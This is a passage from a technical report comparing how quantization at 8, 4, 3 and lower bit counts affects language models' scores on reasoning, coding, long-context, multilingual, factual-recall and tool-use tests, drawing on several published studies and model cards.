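| R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | Liu, Sun and colleagues | 100 | 94 | 78 | 90 |
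| R1-Distill-Llama | 70 billion | Liu, Sun and colleagues | 100 | 97 | 90 | 95 |
| QwQ | 32 billion | Liu, Sun and colleagues | 100 | 98 | 93 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Kurtić and colleagues | 101 | 96 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | Kurtić and colleagues | 100 | 97 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | Kurtić and colleagues | 100 | 99 | – | – |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 4 billion | *CodeQuant2* | – | – | – | 92 |
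| Qwen3 | 8 billion | *CodeQuant2* | – | – | – | 90 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | *CodeQuant2* | – | – | – | 95 |

The first seven rows average scores on AIME, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench. They use the methods that Liu, Sun and colleagues recommend: AWQ for quantizing only weights, and FlatQuant, which learns a separate transformation for each layer to reduce outliers, for quantizing both weights and activations. Only GPQA-Diamond is multiple choice, so correcting for guessing would change little. It would lower the smallest model's 3-bit figure from 66% to 62%, and most of the others by a point or less. The Llama 3.1 rows use scores already corrected for guessing, from six difficult general tests, and their 8-bit column is 8-bit floating point (FP8).

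### Reasoning models from 8 bits to 3

Liu, Sun and colleagues chose reasoning models because these models write thousands of tokens before answering, so small errors can accumulate. Six of the seven are the R1-Distill models. The other, QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen team, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers. The AIME set contained 120 problems from four years of exams, and each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long. The researchers call a copy "lossless" if its average falls by no more than 1 point, "fair" if it falls by 1 to 3 points, and "risky" if it falls by more than 3.

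With weights, activations and the KV cache all at 8 bits, FlatQuant raised four of the seven averages and lowered three. The mean change was −0.04 points, so any real loss is too small for these tests to detect. The choice of method can still matter at this precision. SmoothQuant, which rescales large activation channels, lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 4.4 points. Kurtić and colleagues also found a loss in their 8-bit integer copy of that model, which kept 96.9% of its score, while their FP8 copy kept 100.3%.

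With 4-bit weights, the study's detailed results are a little worse than the lossless quantization described again in its summary. The better of AWQ and GPTQ stayed within the 1-point limit for only three of the seven models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student lost 2.6 points with AWQ and 3.3 with GPTQ.

A 1-point difference in a single comparison could be due to chance, however. Every AIME score in the study corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 120, which suggests that each model answered each question once. If so, the 70-billion-parameter model's five-test average has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.8, or somewhat less if the answers are compared question by question. The results across models are stronger evidence, because AWQ lowered all seven averages, by a mean of 1.8 points. Quantizing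 to 4 bits most plausibly causes a small but real loss.

At 3 bits, AWQ lowered scores by 3.2 to 16.6 points and GPTQ by 2.2 to 27.0. Within the distilled Qwen family, the share of the score lost with AWQ falls as models get larger, from 34% at 1.5 billion parameters to 11% at 7 billion, 7% at 14 billion and 4% at 32 billion.

In a fixed amount of memory or storage, a large model rounded to 3 bits can be better at coding than a small one at 16 bits, even though the large model has lost more to rounding. A 3-bit copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student takes up about 14.5 GB, roughly as much as the 7-billion-parameter student at 16 bits. On LiveCodeBench, the large student scored 51.9% and the small one 35.5%. The 3-bit copy of QwQ, which is the same size, scored 53.0%.

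### Model family and training method

Model size explains only part of the loss. At 3 bits, the 70-billion-parameter Llama student lost 7.2 points with AWQ, more than twice as much as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student. Among the smaller models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 13.4 points and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen lost 6.8, although both were trained on the same R1 output. With GPTQ the gap was wider, as the Llama lost 27.0 points and the Qwen lost 4.5.

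The order reverses once activations are rounded too. With everything at 4 bits, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen lost 10.4 points and the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 5.8. Liu, Sun and colleagues traced much of Qwen's weakness to extreme outliers in the biases (constants added to a layer's output) of the layers that produce the KV cache. The two smallest Qwen students have these outliers, and the larger ones degrade much less. Results for rounding weights alone are therefore a poor guide to the effect of rounding activations as well.

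Liu, Sun and colleagues also conclude that models trained with reinforcement learning are more fragile than distilled ones. AWQ at 3 bits lowered QwQ's AIME score by 15 points and the score of the distilled Qwen model of the same size by 10. They speculate that a distilled student learns general and stable ways of reasoning from its teacher, while reinforcement learning produces more specialized behaviour that is easier to disturb.

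Their own results support this conclusion only weakly. With GPTQ at 3 bits, QwQ lost 0.8 points on AIME and the distilled model lost 4.2. Across all five tests, QwQ lost 2.2 and the distilled model 4.8. QwQ also lost less under FlatQuant with 4-bit weights and activations, 0.8 points against 2.3. But it lost more than the distilled model with both methods when the KV cache was cut to 3 bits. Because there is only one model of each kind, and which one loses more depends on the method, the comparison can't show that the type of training causes the difference.

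### General knowledge, chat and code

Quantizing weights to 4 bits lowers scores even less on tasks with shorter answers. Kurtić and colleagues tested 4-bit copies of Llama 3.1 on two collections of general tests. The older collection consists largely of knowledge and common-sense questions and primary-school arithmetic. On it, the copies kept 98.7% of the original model's score at 8 billion parameters, 99.5% at 70 billion and almost 100% at 405 billion. On the newer collection, which includes graduate-level science and competition mathematics, they kept 96.1%, 97.4% and 98.9%.

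On that harder collection, 8-bit integer copies had surprisingly little advantage over copies with 4-bit weights. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the 8-bit integer copy kept 98.3% and the 4-bit copy 98.9%. On the hardest mathematics problems, the 8-bit copy's score fell from 38.9 to 35.8, while the 4-bit copy's fell only to 37.6. The 8-bit integer format rounds the activations, while the 4-bit copy leaves them at 16 bits, so Kurtić and colleagues conclude that rounding activations to integers does more harm than rounding weights. FP8 avoids most of this harm because the values it can represent are closer together near zero.

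In coding, the 8-bit copies kept 99.9% of their originals' performance on average and the 4-bit copies kept 98.9%. On Arena-Hard, where another language model judges answers to 500 difficult requests, the smallest model's win rate fell from 25.8% to 24.0% with 4-bit weights and the largest model's fell from 67.4% to 66.5%, both within the margin of error. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long documents, the two smaller models lost between 1 and 2 points.

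The copies write different text from the original even when the quality is the same. Answers from the 4-bit copy of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.58 against the original's answers on a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, and 0.94 on a measure of shared meaning. Flips on multiple-choice tests follow the same pattern.

Other developers' measurements support the result for 8 bits. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model built mainly for Indian languages, compares FP8 and 16-bit versions on 32 tests. Seventeen scores were higher in FP8, 15 were lower, and the mean change was +0.06 points. Only three scores moved by more than 2 points, all on tests with at most 541 questions. The FP8 file takes up 32 GB instead of 63.5 GB, so quantization halved this model's storage with no measurable overall loss on these tests.

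### Four bits for activations too

Converting weights, activations and the KV cache directly to MXFP4 is the simplest way to make a W4A4 copy, but it works badly for reasoning models. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that it lowered average scores by 12 to 60 points. FlatQuant reduced the losses to between 0.8 and 10.4 points, which shows that much of the damage came from the conversion method rather than the bit count.

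NVFP4 has finer scales, but it can also fail without correction. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026), which proposes a rival format, found that direct conversion to NVFP4 reduced Mistral-7B to roughly random guessing. The other models it tested did not break down this way, so the failure depends on how the model's numbers are distributed.

*CodeQuant2* reports newer results on three small reasoning models. Its method combines rotations, rescaling and unevenly spaced weight values, and fine-tunes them on calibration text. The whole procedure takes about 75 minutes on one GPU. Average scores on six mathematics and coding tests fell from 83.8% to 77.0% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, from 80.5% to 72.4% for Qwen3-8B, and from 60.3% to 57.5% for Phi-4-reasoning.

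The same comparison includes older methods, and the scores of the two Qwen3 models vary widely between methods. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 15.1% with QuaRot, 49.4% with another codebook method called SqueezeLLM, and 66.4% with *CodeQuant2*'s predecessor. However, two of the rival methods were designed for weights alone, and Liu, Yin and colleagues had to extend them to cover activations. The low scores of these two methods are therefore weak evidence of how well they perform in their intended use.

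Most of the loss that remained for Qwen3-8B came from quantizing the activations. With 4-bit weights and activations, its score on AIME 2025 fell from 62.5% to 47.9%, but with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations it fell only to 61.3%. On AIME 2026 it fell from 64.6% to 50.4% with 4-bit activations and did not fall with 8-bit activations. The results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking were less clear-cut. Even with 8-bit activations, it lost 9 points on AIME 2025, though less than 2 on AIME 2026.

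All these figures are for a partly quantized network. *CodeQuant2* rounds five of the seven large matrices in each layer and leaves the other two at their original precision, so a fully 4-bit copy would probably lose more capability.

### The largest open models already come in 4 bits

Several of the largest models with published weights have no 16-bit release to compare against. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, trained its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 with simulated rounding. According to NVIDIA, this began at supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers, and used 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the card for an earlier Moonshot model, also describes a 4-bit integer release and calls the resulting savings in time and memory "lossless".

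Most of the 4-bit numbers in Kimi K3 are in its experts, which are blocks of weights. The network uses only a few experts for each token, but they hold most of the parameters in models of this kind. NVIDIA's model card (2026) describes the company's own version of Kimi K3, in which it converted the experts from MXFP4 to NVFP4 and rounded parts of the remaining network to 8 bits. The download is about 1.6 TB, or 4.6 bits per parameter, and would be 5.6 TB at 16 bits. No score changed by more than 0.8 points on six tests covering science questions, coding, long documents, images and work in a computer terminal. GPQA-Diamond went from 93.2% to 92.8%, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 80.3% to 80.2%.

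DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.65 trillion parameters, gave a similar result. NVIDIA (2026) compared its NVFP4 version of the August 2026 release with DeepSeek's original, and scores on six tests changed by −0.9 to +1.8 points. Four of the six tests were run only once, so changes of this size are likely to be noise. NVIDIA's model card labels the original "FP8", but that is probably only partly correct. AMD, which made its own NVFP4 copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, describes the experts in DeepSeek's files as MXFP4 and only the rest as FP8. If the August release has the same layout, NVIDIA also converted one 4-bit format into another.

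These results don't belong in the table because they don't measure how much capability a model loses when it is quantized from 16 bits to 4. They do show that some of the most capable open models are available at full capability at about 4.6 bits per parameter. The 1.6 TB file of Kimi K3, for example, is the full-capability model.

Careless conversion between two 4-bit formats can reduce a model's accuracy. MXFP4 and NVFP4 differ only in their scales, so a converter can in principle keep each value and carry over its scale, which adds almost no error. A converter that calculates new scales has to round the values a second time. Red Hat AI made a simple NVFP4 conversion of the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash and warns that its accuracy is noticeably lower. It attributes the loss to starting from an already quantized model and to the differences between the formats, and suggests that GPTQ could recover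 some of it.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super has a true 16-bit reference. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a median recovery of 99.5% over 35 tests for the model's NVFP4 copy. NVIDIA had trained that copy further to imitate the original, so the figure reflects the combined effect of rounding and the extra training.

### Two bits and below

There is less evidence for the lowest bit counts. In *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, Migdał describes a small test by the consultancy Quesma of one model at five levels of compression, on a budget of about $3,000. The copies were in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers.

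The bit counts on such files' labels are misleadingly low. At 16 bits the model takes up 55 GB, which implies about 27.5 billion parameters. Its "4-bit" file is 17 GB, or 4.9 bits per parameter. The "2-bit" file is 10.7 GB, or 3.1 bits, and the smallest "1-bit" file is 6.2 GB, or 1.8 bits. This is presumably because the makers of these files keep the more sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. By the same arithmetic, the 3-bit copies of 32-billion-parameter models in the study by Liu, Sun and colleagues average about 3.6 bits, half a bit more than Migdał's "2-bit" file.

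The 4-bit file matched the original on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and scored about the same on GPQA-Diamond and on IFBench, a test of following instructions. The 2-bit file also matched the original on IFBench, but scored slightly lower on GPQA-Diamond and noticeably lower on Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks. For a model that solves 70% of them, a single run has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the 4-bit file could be several points worse than the original despite matching it here. The exact files tested are no longer available, because their publisher replaced most of them soon after the test.

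At 1 bit, both files scored around the level of random guessing on GPQA-Diamond, with the smaller one below it. More reasoning lowered their scores because they more often used up their token budget and returned no answer. The publisher of the smaller file says it still picks the same next token as the original about 72% of the time, so high agreement on single tokens doesn't guarantee that a copy can finish a long chain of reasoning.

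This evidence is limited, since it comes from one model tested on a consultancy's budget and doesn't include a true 2-bit copy. The formula that Ouyang and colleagues fitted, described in the previous section, implies that loss rises about nine times as much at 2 bits as at 3. The smallest reasoning models already lose a third of their score with 3-bit weights, so a small model at a true 2 bits would probably keep little reasoning ability without a much better method or further training.

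### Why studies of 4-bit copies disagree

Reported losses at 4 bits range from none to nearly the whole score. In tests by Liu, Sun and colleagues, directly converting weights, activations and KV cache to MXFP4 cut the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's average score from 63.3 to 2.9. A study discussed in the section on further training found losses of up to 32% on the mathematics test MATH. The range reflects both real differences between copies and differences in how researchers tested them.

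**Method.** Kurtić and colleagues quantized the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to 4-bit weights, once with GPTQ and once with AWQ. AWQ scored 0.2 points higher on the general tests, but on chat and coding GPTQ averaged 52.3 and AWQ 49.4, compared with 53.7 for the original. They attribute GPTQ's higher average to a better rule for clipping large weights and better calibration text. An earlier study had found that an 8-bit integer copy of the 405-billion-parameter model scored 10 points below the FP8 copy, but Kurtić and colleagues report that careful tuning reduced the gap to 0.7.

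The choice of calibration text alone can have a large effect on scores. Liu, Sun and colleagues made two 3-bit copies of their smallest model with GPTQ. The copy calibrated on encyclopaedia articles had an average score of 28.3, and the one calibrated on worked mathematics had 38.1. With AWQ the difference was only 1.8 points. A poor match between method and model can lower scores even more. When they cut this model's KV cache to 4 bits, the average was 47.4 with one method and 2.5 with another, because the second could not handle the outliers in the biases. Testing only the second method would have wrongly suggested that the model cannot work with a 4-bit cache.

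**Group size.** The W4A16 copies in the table have one scale for every 128 weights. *CodeQuant2* gives all methods a single scale or codebook for each row, which typically contains thousands of weights. Under that restriction, QuaRot reduced Qwen3-8B's AIME 2025 score from 62.5% to 20.0%, even with 8-bit activations. Kurtić and colleagues' 4-bit copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama student fell only from 49.3% to 46.3% on the 2024 exam. Both copies count as "4-bit". The models and methods also differ, so group size can't account for the whole gap, but the previous section's formula for rounding noise predicts a large penalty for one scale per row.

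Studies that focus on small models usually find larger losses from quantization. In Kurtić and colleagues' tests of the R1-Distill models, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept 93.5% of its original score with 4-bit weights, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models kept at least 99%.

**Token limits.** A reasoning model can fail a question because it runs out of tokens. Liu, Sun and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens for each answer, and NVIDIA allowed 65,536 on most of its tests of Kimi K3. *Replay the Curvature* (2026), a study of NVFP4 copies of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, allowed 8,192. The models that Liu, Sun and colleagues tested wrote answers of more than 10,000 tokens on AIME. A limit of 8,192 would cut off many such answers from both the copy and the original, which can hide a real difference between them. If the copy writes longer answers than the original, the limit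 exaggerates how much capability the copy has lost.

Some models also return empty answers. On IFBench, the Indian-language model's FP8 version gave no answer to 11.7% of questions and the 16-bit version gave none to 10.3%, but the two sets of questions only partly overlapped. The model's developers left IFBench out of their average because its score depended on both the ability to follow instructions and the ability to stop generating.

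The two larger studies both tested all six R1-Distill models, and neither consistently reports higher recovery. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama student at 4 bits, Kurtić and colleagues report 98.3% recovery, while Liu, Sun and colleagues' figures come to 96–97%. For the smallest Qwen student, Kurtić and colleagues report only 93.5%, while Liu, Sun and colleagues' figures again come to 96–97%. If better tuning explained the difference, the same study should report higher recovery on both models. Much of the gap is probably due to chance and to the different sets of tests.

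In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an NVFP4 copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 3.8 points below the original on GSM8K and 1.3 points below it on MMLU. Kurtić and colleagues' 4-bit copy of a model with the same name and size lost nothing on GSM8K. The newer comparison used 200 questions per test and a different number format, and its unquantized model scored 57.7% on MMLU, against 68.3% or more in Kurtić and colleagues' tests. *Inference for Reasoning Models* limits its conclusion to the two files and the software it tested, and warns against approving a 4-bit copy for mathematics or code because it did well on a knowledge test.

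**Averaging.** How a study combines its test scores can also change the result. *Replay the Curvature* weights each test by its number of questions, out of 15,461 in total. If it uses all of MMLU-Pro, the 12,032-question successor to MMLU, that test makes up 78% of the overall score. A copy that lost 10 points on HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, would then lose only 0.1 points overall. With an average that weights every test equally, as Liu, Sun and colleagues' does, it would lose more than 1 point.

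## Where do the losses from quantization concentrate?

Quantization reduces performance most on long reasoning, code and tasks with many steps, especially in small models. Tests with short answers can show almost none of this loss. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) reports the results below for two reasoning models converted to 3-bit weights with AWQ. Qwen3-4B has 4 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B has 30 billion, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token.

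| Test | Qwen3-4B score | Qwen3-4B reasoning tokens per question | Qwen3-30B score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 76.7 → 20.0 | 21,307 → 30,924 | 86.7 → 73.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 15 → 2 | 13,459 → 61,590 | 21 → 15 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 70 → 44 | 7,796 → 13,876 | 71 → 64 |
| MBPP (elementary Python tasks) | 92 → 41 | 4,692 → 49,609 | 89 → 74 |
| BBH (mixed multi-step puzzles) | 87 → 78 | 2,674 → 7,599 | 84 → 88 |
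| GSM8K | 94 → 89 | 1,139 → 1,529 | 97 → 96 |
| MMLU-Pro | 60 → 57 | – | 80 → 72 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 50 → 48 | – | 59 → 56 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81 → 76 | – | 80 → 78 |

The small model lost an average of 27 points on the six reasoning tests and 3 points on the three general ones. The larger model lost 6 points on the reasoning tests and 4 on the general ones, so only the small model shows a sharp split between the two kinds of test. Even with milder quantization, the general average can hide losses on reasoning tests. When Lian and colleagues simply rounded Qwen3-4B to 4 bits, its general average rose by 1.7 points, while its scores fell to 50.0 on AIME and 65 on MBPP.

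AWQ was one of the worst methods for the small model at 3 bits. With GPTQ, the same model still scored 63.3 on AIME and 88 on MBPP. Accuracy also depended on the calibration text. The 3-bit GPTQ copy averaged 28% when calibrated on encyclopaedia text and 65% when calibrated on the original model's own mathematical reasoning.

The samples are small, with one answer to each of the 30 AIME problems and to each of 100 questions from every other test. The two big losses, on AIME and MBPP, are still far too large to be chance. The copy solved 6 AIME problems while the original solved 23, and the MBPP loss is about nine times its standard error. The small loss on MMLU-Pro is much less certain. If the two models' scores are treated as independent, the data are consistent with anything from a 17-point loss to an 11-point gain.

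PIQA offers only two options, so after correcting for guessing the copy kept 84% of the original's score there, not 94%.

### Longer reasoning

The token counts in the table point to a second kind of loss. Lian and colleagues measure it with a token inflation ratio:

inflation = (*L*_copy − *L*_original) ÷ *L*_original × 100%

where *L* is the average number of reasoning tokens per question. On AIME that gives (30,924 − 21,307) ÷ 21,307, or 45%. For the 3-bit AWQ copy of Qwen3-4B, the average over six tests was 276%, but the two coding tests account for most of that, and the median is 131%. An average of nearly 50,000 tokens on elementary programming tasks suggests that some answers went round in circles until they reached a limit. For Qwen3-30B the average was 33% with AWQ and 19% with GPTQ.

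At 4 bits the increase was much smaller, between 4% and 14% for AWQ and GPTQ on the two models, but it can still cancel the speedup. The 4-bit software produced tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, yet Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds on the BBH questions at 4 bits, compared with 285 seconds at 16 bits.

Liu, Sun and colleagues reported that quantized copies that kept their accuracy, such as those with 4-bit weights or with everything at 8 bits, did not write longer answers. Their 3-bit copies did, especially the smallest ones. Their results agree with those of Lian and colleagues at 3 bits. At 4 bits the two studies differ by an amount that could easily be noise, since the change in length on single tests in Lian and colleagues' data ranged from −7% to +36% for AWQ and GPTQ.

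Quantization lengthened Qwen3-30B's reasoning more on questions that the original model had answered correctly. Lian and colleagues conclude that a quantized model needs extra steps to reach an answer it could previously reach directly. Selection may explain part of this, because the questions the original got right include some where it happened to find a short route. A slightly disturbed model would take longer on those even if it were no worse.

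### Long inputs and other languages

Quantized models also lose accuracy on long inputs, even when the answer is short. Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In two of their tests, the model had to retrieve a few facts hidden in up to 128,000 tokens of text. Averaged over all tasks, the 8-bit copies lost less than 1 point, AWQ lost 1.8 and 4-bit GPTQ lost 2.7. NF4 lost the most, at 6.9 points. NF4 is a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values, and common software applies it by default while loading a model, without calibration text.

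The losses grew with the length of the input. At 128,000 tokens, the worst average loss for a 4-bit method was 23 points. Kurtić and colleagues found a loss of only 1 to 2 points on RULER, one of these tests, but their average included much shorter inputs. Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors build up in the numbers that encode each token's position, but they did not test that explanation.

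An average over models can hide large losses, just as an average over tests can. On multilingual retrieval, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with NF4, while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6. The two models are nearly the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Model family can't explain it either, because over all tasks the 8-billion-parameter Llama gained 0.6 points with NF4 while the 70-billion-parameter one lost 32.

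Llama 3.1 70B may also account for most of NF4's extra loss outside English. With 4-bit weights, retrieval scores in English fell by 2.1 to 4.6 points. With NF4, they fell by 14 points in other widely used languages and by 8.4 in four languages with small Wikipedias (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil). These figures appear to be averages over the five models. If so, the 59-point drop in Llama 3.1 70B adds about 12 points to the average loss over all languages.

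AWQ lowered scores by 4.7 points in the four less-resourced languages, and Mekala and colleagues found the losses outside English statistically significant. They found no consistent penalty for languages that don't use the Latin script. At 8 bits, scores fell by no more than 1.3 points in any group of languages.

### Small models

*Exploring the Trade-Offs* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) evaluated quantized models with 1 to 405 billion parameters on 13 sets of tests. The smallest, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, scored nearly as well at 8 bits as it did unquantized, but with 4-bit GPTQ its GSM8K score fell from 33.4 to 8.0. Its MMLU score fell less, from 45.4 to 40.2, so even in a model this small, the ability to recognize the right answer to an exam question survived much better than the ability to solve math word problems. With the same 4-bit method, the 3-billion-parameter version's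 GSM8K score fell only from 64.5 to 60.2.

Bao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *RATIO*, found a similar split in the smallest R1-Distill model. With 3-bit GPTQ weights, its score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 73.2 to 10.4, or 14% of the original. Its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 36.4 to 31.8, or 60% of the original after correcting for guessing, but this drop is small enough that it could be sampling error.

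Results for such fragile copies vary a lot between laboratories. Two studies tested copies of the same model made with the same method, bit count and group size, and the original scored 85.6 on MATH-500 in both. The copy in Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, scored 71.6, while Bao and colleagues' copy scored 54.0. Different calibration text could produce a gap of this size.

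Large models can also lose capability at 8 bits. Lee and colleagues' 8-bit GPTQ copy of Llama 3.1 70B lost 13.7 points on GPQA and 8.8 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and did worse on average than the 4-bit copies. A poor quantization recipe is a more likely explanation than the one Lee and colleagues suggest, a reversal of the usual trend in larger models. Mekala and colleagues saw a noticeable loss when they applied the default 8-bit GPTQ recipe to the same model, and the loss disappeared once they also rescaled the large activation channels.

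The 4-bit AWQ copy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama gained 0.3 points on the average of six older tests but lost 28.7 on IFEval, where the GPTQ copy lost only 3.3. Lee and colleagues did not run the unquantized model themselves, so the comparison may mix results from two test set-ups. A drop this isolated is more likely to come from a fault in one file or prompt format than from 4-bit rounding in general.

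### Factual recall

There is only weak evidence that quantized models lose rarely stated facts first, even though they have seen those facts only a few times. Mekala and colleagues asked models to write biographies of 100 subjects, from very rare to very frequent in Wikipedia, and scored the claims for accuracy. The 4-bit methods lowered the scores by 1.3 to 2.1 points, and only the NF4 result was statistically significant. The largest drops, up to 3.7 points, were for the most frequent subjects.

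That doesn't show that quantization preserves rare facts, because the originals already did badly on rare subjects and the copies' scores had little room to fall. Much of the measured decline also came from answers with no checkable claim, which scored zero but don't necessarily mean the model lost the facts. Llama 3.1 70B gave such answers 29% of the time at 16 bits and 52% with NF4.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading unquantized models store rare facts almost as reliably as popular ones but have more trouble recalling them. Rounding a model's weights could plausibly make this recall harder without erasing the facts. A multiple-choice test might not detect the change, because the model only has to recognize the answer among the options.

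*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested factual recall with three quantization methods at several bit widths. It reports modest losses, which were larger in the smaller models of a family. Fewer bits did not always mean worse recall, and a few quantized models did better than their originals. Quantization therefore seems to harm factual recall less than long reasoning, though recall of the rarest facts remains poorly tested.

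### Tool use over many steps

An AI agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools, such as a search function or a file system, and one wrong call can spoil every step after it. Lian and colleagues tested this with GPTQ copies of the two Qwen3 models on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

| Model | Original | 4 bits | 3 bits | Kept at 3 bits, tool use | Kept at 3 bits, six reasoning tests |
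|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.1 | 50.9 | 31.4 | 60% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B | 55.9 | 54.1 | 47.3 | 85% | almost 100% |

At 3 bits, the smaller GPTQ copy lost two fifths of its tool-use score, a loss that could not have been predicted from the copies' reasoning scores, which were nearly intact. The sample for tool use is also better than for the other tests. All the scores are multiples of one eighth of a percentage point, which suggests a test of 800 tasks and a standard error of about 2.5 points for each difference. Both 3-bit losses are much larger than that error, and both 4-bit losses are within it.

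The copies made about as many tool calls as the originals, roughly 7.5 per task. They evidently made worse calls or misread the results, but the published figures don't distinguish between these two errors.

Few other studies of compression have looked at agents. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) introduced ACBench, which tests compressed models on carrying out actions, planning workflows, handling long inputs and some practical applications. The study used default settings for every method and did not vary the group size, so its results describe copies a user might make without tuning, not the best quantization can achieve.

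### Do hard tasks lose the most?

Liu, Sun and colleagues think harder tasks lose more, having found losses up to four times as large on AIME as on primary-school arithmetic. When they quantized the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student to 4 bits throughout, it lost 4.2 points on AIME, 1.4 on MATH-500 and none on GSM8K. Lee and colleagues disagree. In their tests, MMLU scores hardly changed with AWQ, while scores on supposedly easier common-sense tests sometimes fell by more than 3 points. They conclude that quantization magnifies a model's existing weaknesses.

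Much of the disagreement comes from different ways of measuring loss. The next table uses Lee and colleagues' scores for 4-bit AWQ copies on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

| Llama model | GSM8K | Points lost | Share kept | Hardest MATH level | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 1 billion | 33.4 → 18.0 | 15.4 | 54% | 4.2 → 1.6 | 2.6 | 37% |
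| 3.2, 3 billion | 64.5 → 61.4 | 3.1 | 95% | 11.2 → 8.3 | 2.9 | 74% |
| 3.1, 8 billion | 76.7 → 73.4 | 3.3 | 96% | 11.7 → 10.0 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 3.1, 70 billion | 88.7 → 90.8 | −2.1 | 102% | 28.7 → 27.9 | 0.8 | 97% |
| 3.3, 70 billion | 90.8 → 88.2 | 2.7 | 97% | 31.0 → 29.4 | 1.5 | 95% |

Whether quantization appears to do more harm on easy or hard tests can depend on how the loss is measured. Four of the five models lost more points on the easy test, but all five lost a larger share of the original model's score on the hard test. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance. The older Llama 2 models are excluded because they scored below 3 on the hard test, too low for a stable ratio.

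Scores fall little on problems that the original model nearly always or never solves, so the loss in points should be greatest on tests where it succeeds about half the time. For Liu, Sun and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, that test was AIME, where it scored 62, compared with 94 on GSM8K. Lee and colleagues' models were not trained to reason at length and scored close to the floor on the hardest mathematics, so they had few points to lose there. Both studies' findings can therefore be correct for the models they tested.

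Difficulty explains only part of the pattern. Qwen3-4B originally scored 92 on MBPP, one of its easiest tests, but lost 51 points there. It lost 5 points on GSM8K, where its original score was nearly identical. The tests differ in length, since the original model needed four times as many tokens for MBPP. Code may also be more sensitive to small errors, because a single wrong character can make a program fail. Liu, Sun and colleagues' own data include a similar case, in which their 32-billion-parameter model with 3-bit GPTQ weights lost 4.2 points on AIME and 13.8 on LiveCodeBench.

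Lee and colleagues also saw the largest drops in coding and science when GPT-4 graded open-ended conversations. When they checked answers by hand, they found that part of this was due to style, because GPT-4 often marked code down for having fewer examples or comments. They also found that it sometimes accepted wrong answers in other categories.

Liu, Sun and colleagues split MATH-500 into its five official difficulty levels and again found larger losses on the harder problems. But harder problems also need longer answers, so this comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of length. A cleaner test would compare problems of one kind that differ in difficulty but need equally long answers.

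### Do small errors compound?

The usual explanation for the losses on long answers is that small errors accumulate. Suppose rounding adds a chance *e* of a fatal mistake at each step of an argument. The chance of getting through *n* steps without one is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is one in a thousand, the copy loses 1% of its answers over 10 steps and 26% over 300. The table at the start of this section fits this idea fairly well. The share of its score that Qwen3-4B kept (corrected for guessing on GPQA-Diamond) rises almost steadily as the tests' reasoning gets shorter, from 13–26% on LiveCodeBench and AIME to 95% on GSM8K. This is a correlation across six tests that also differ in subject and difficulty. Liu, Sun and colleagues only speculate that accumulated error explains why their quantized copies gained less from longer reasoning than the originals did.

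*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran models at different numerical precisions, always taking the most likely next token, and found that 30–64% of answers diverged. Divergence depended on how often the two leading tokens were nearly tied. Longer reasoning did not raise the share of divergent answers over the lengths tested, which is evidence against the idea that losses grow simply because outputs are longer. However, two divergent answers can both be correct, and this evidence comes from higher precisions than quantized models use. Low-bit rounding disturbs a model far more than a switch between 16-bit formats does.

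Lotfi and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by feeding identical text to the 16-bit version of the smallest R1-Distill model and to its 3-bit AWQ copy, then comparing the probabilities each gave to the next token. The probabilities were close for mathematical symbols and numbers, and differed most at words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. The gap also tended to be larger where the original model was less certain, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Rounding thus does most of its damage where the reasoning could go in several directions, much as it flips multiple-choice answers that the model only narrowly preferred.

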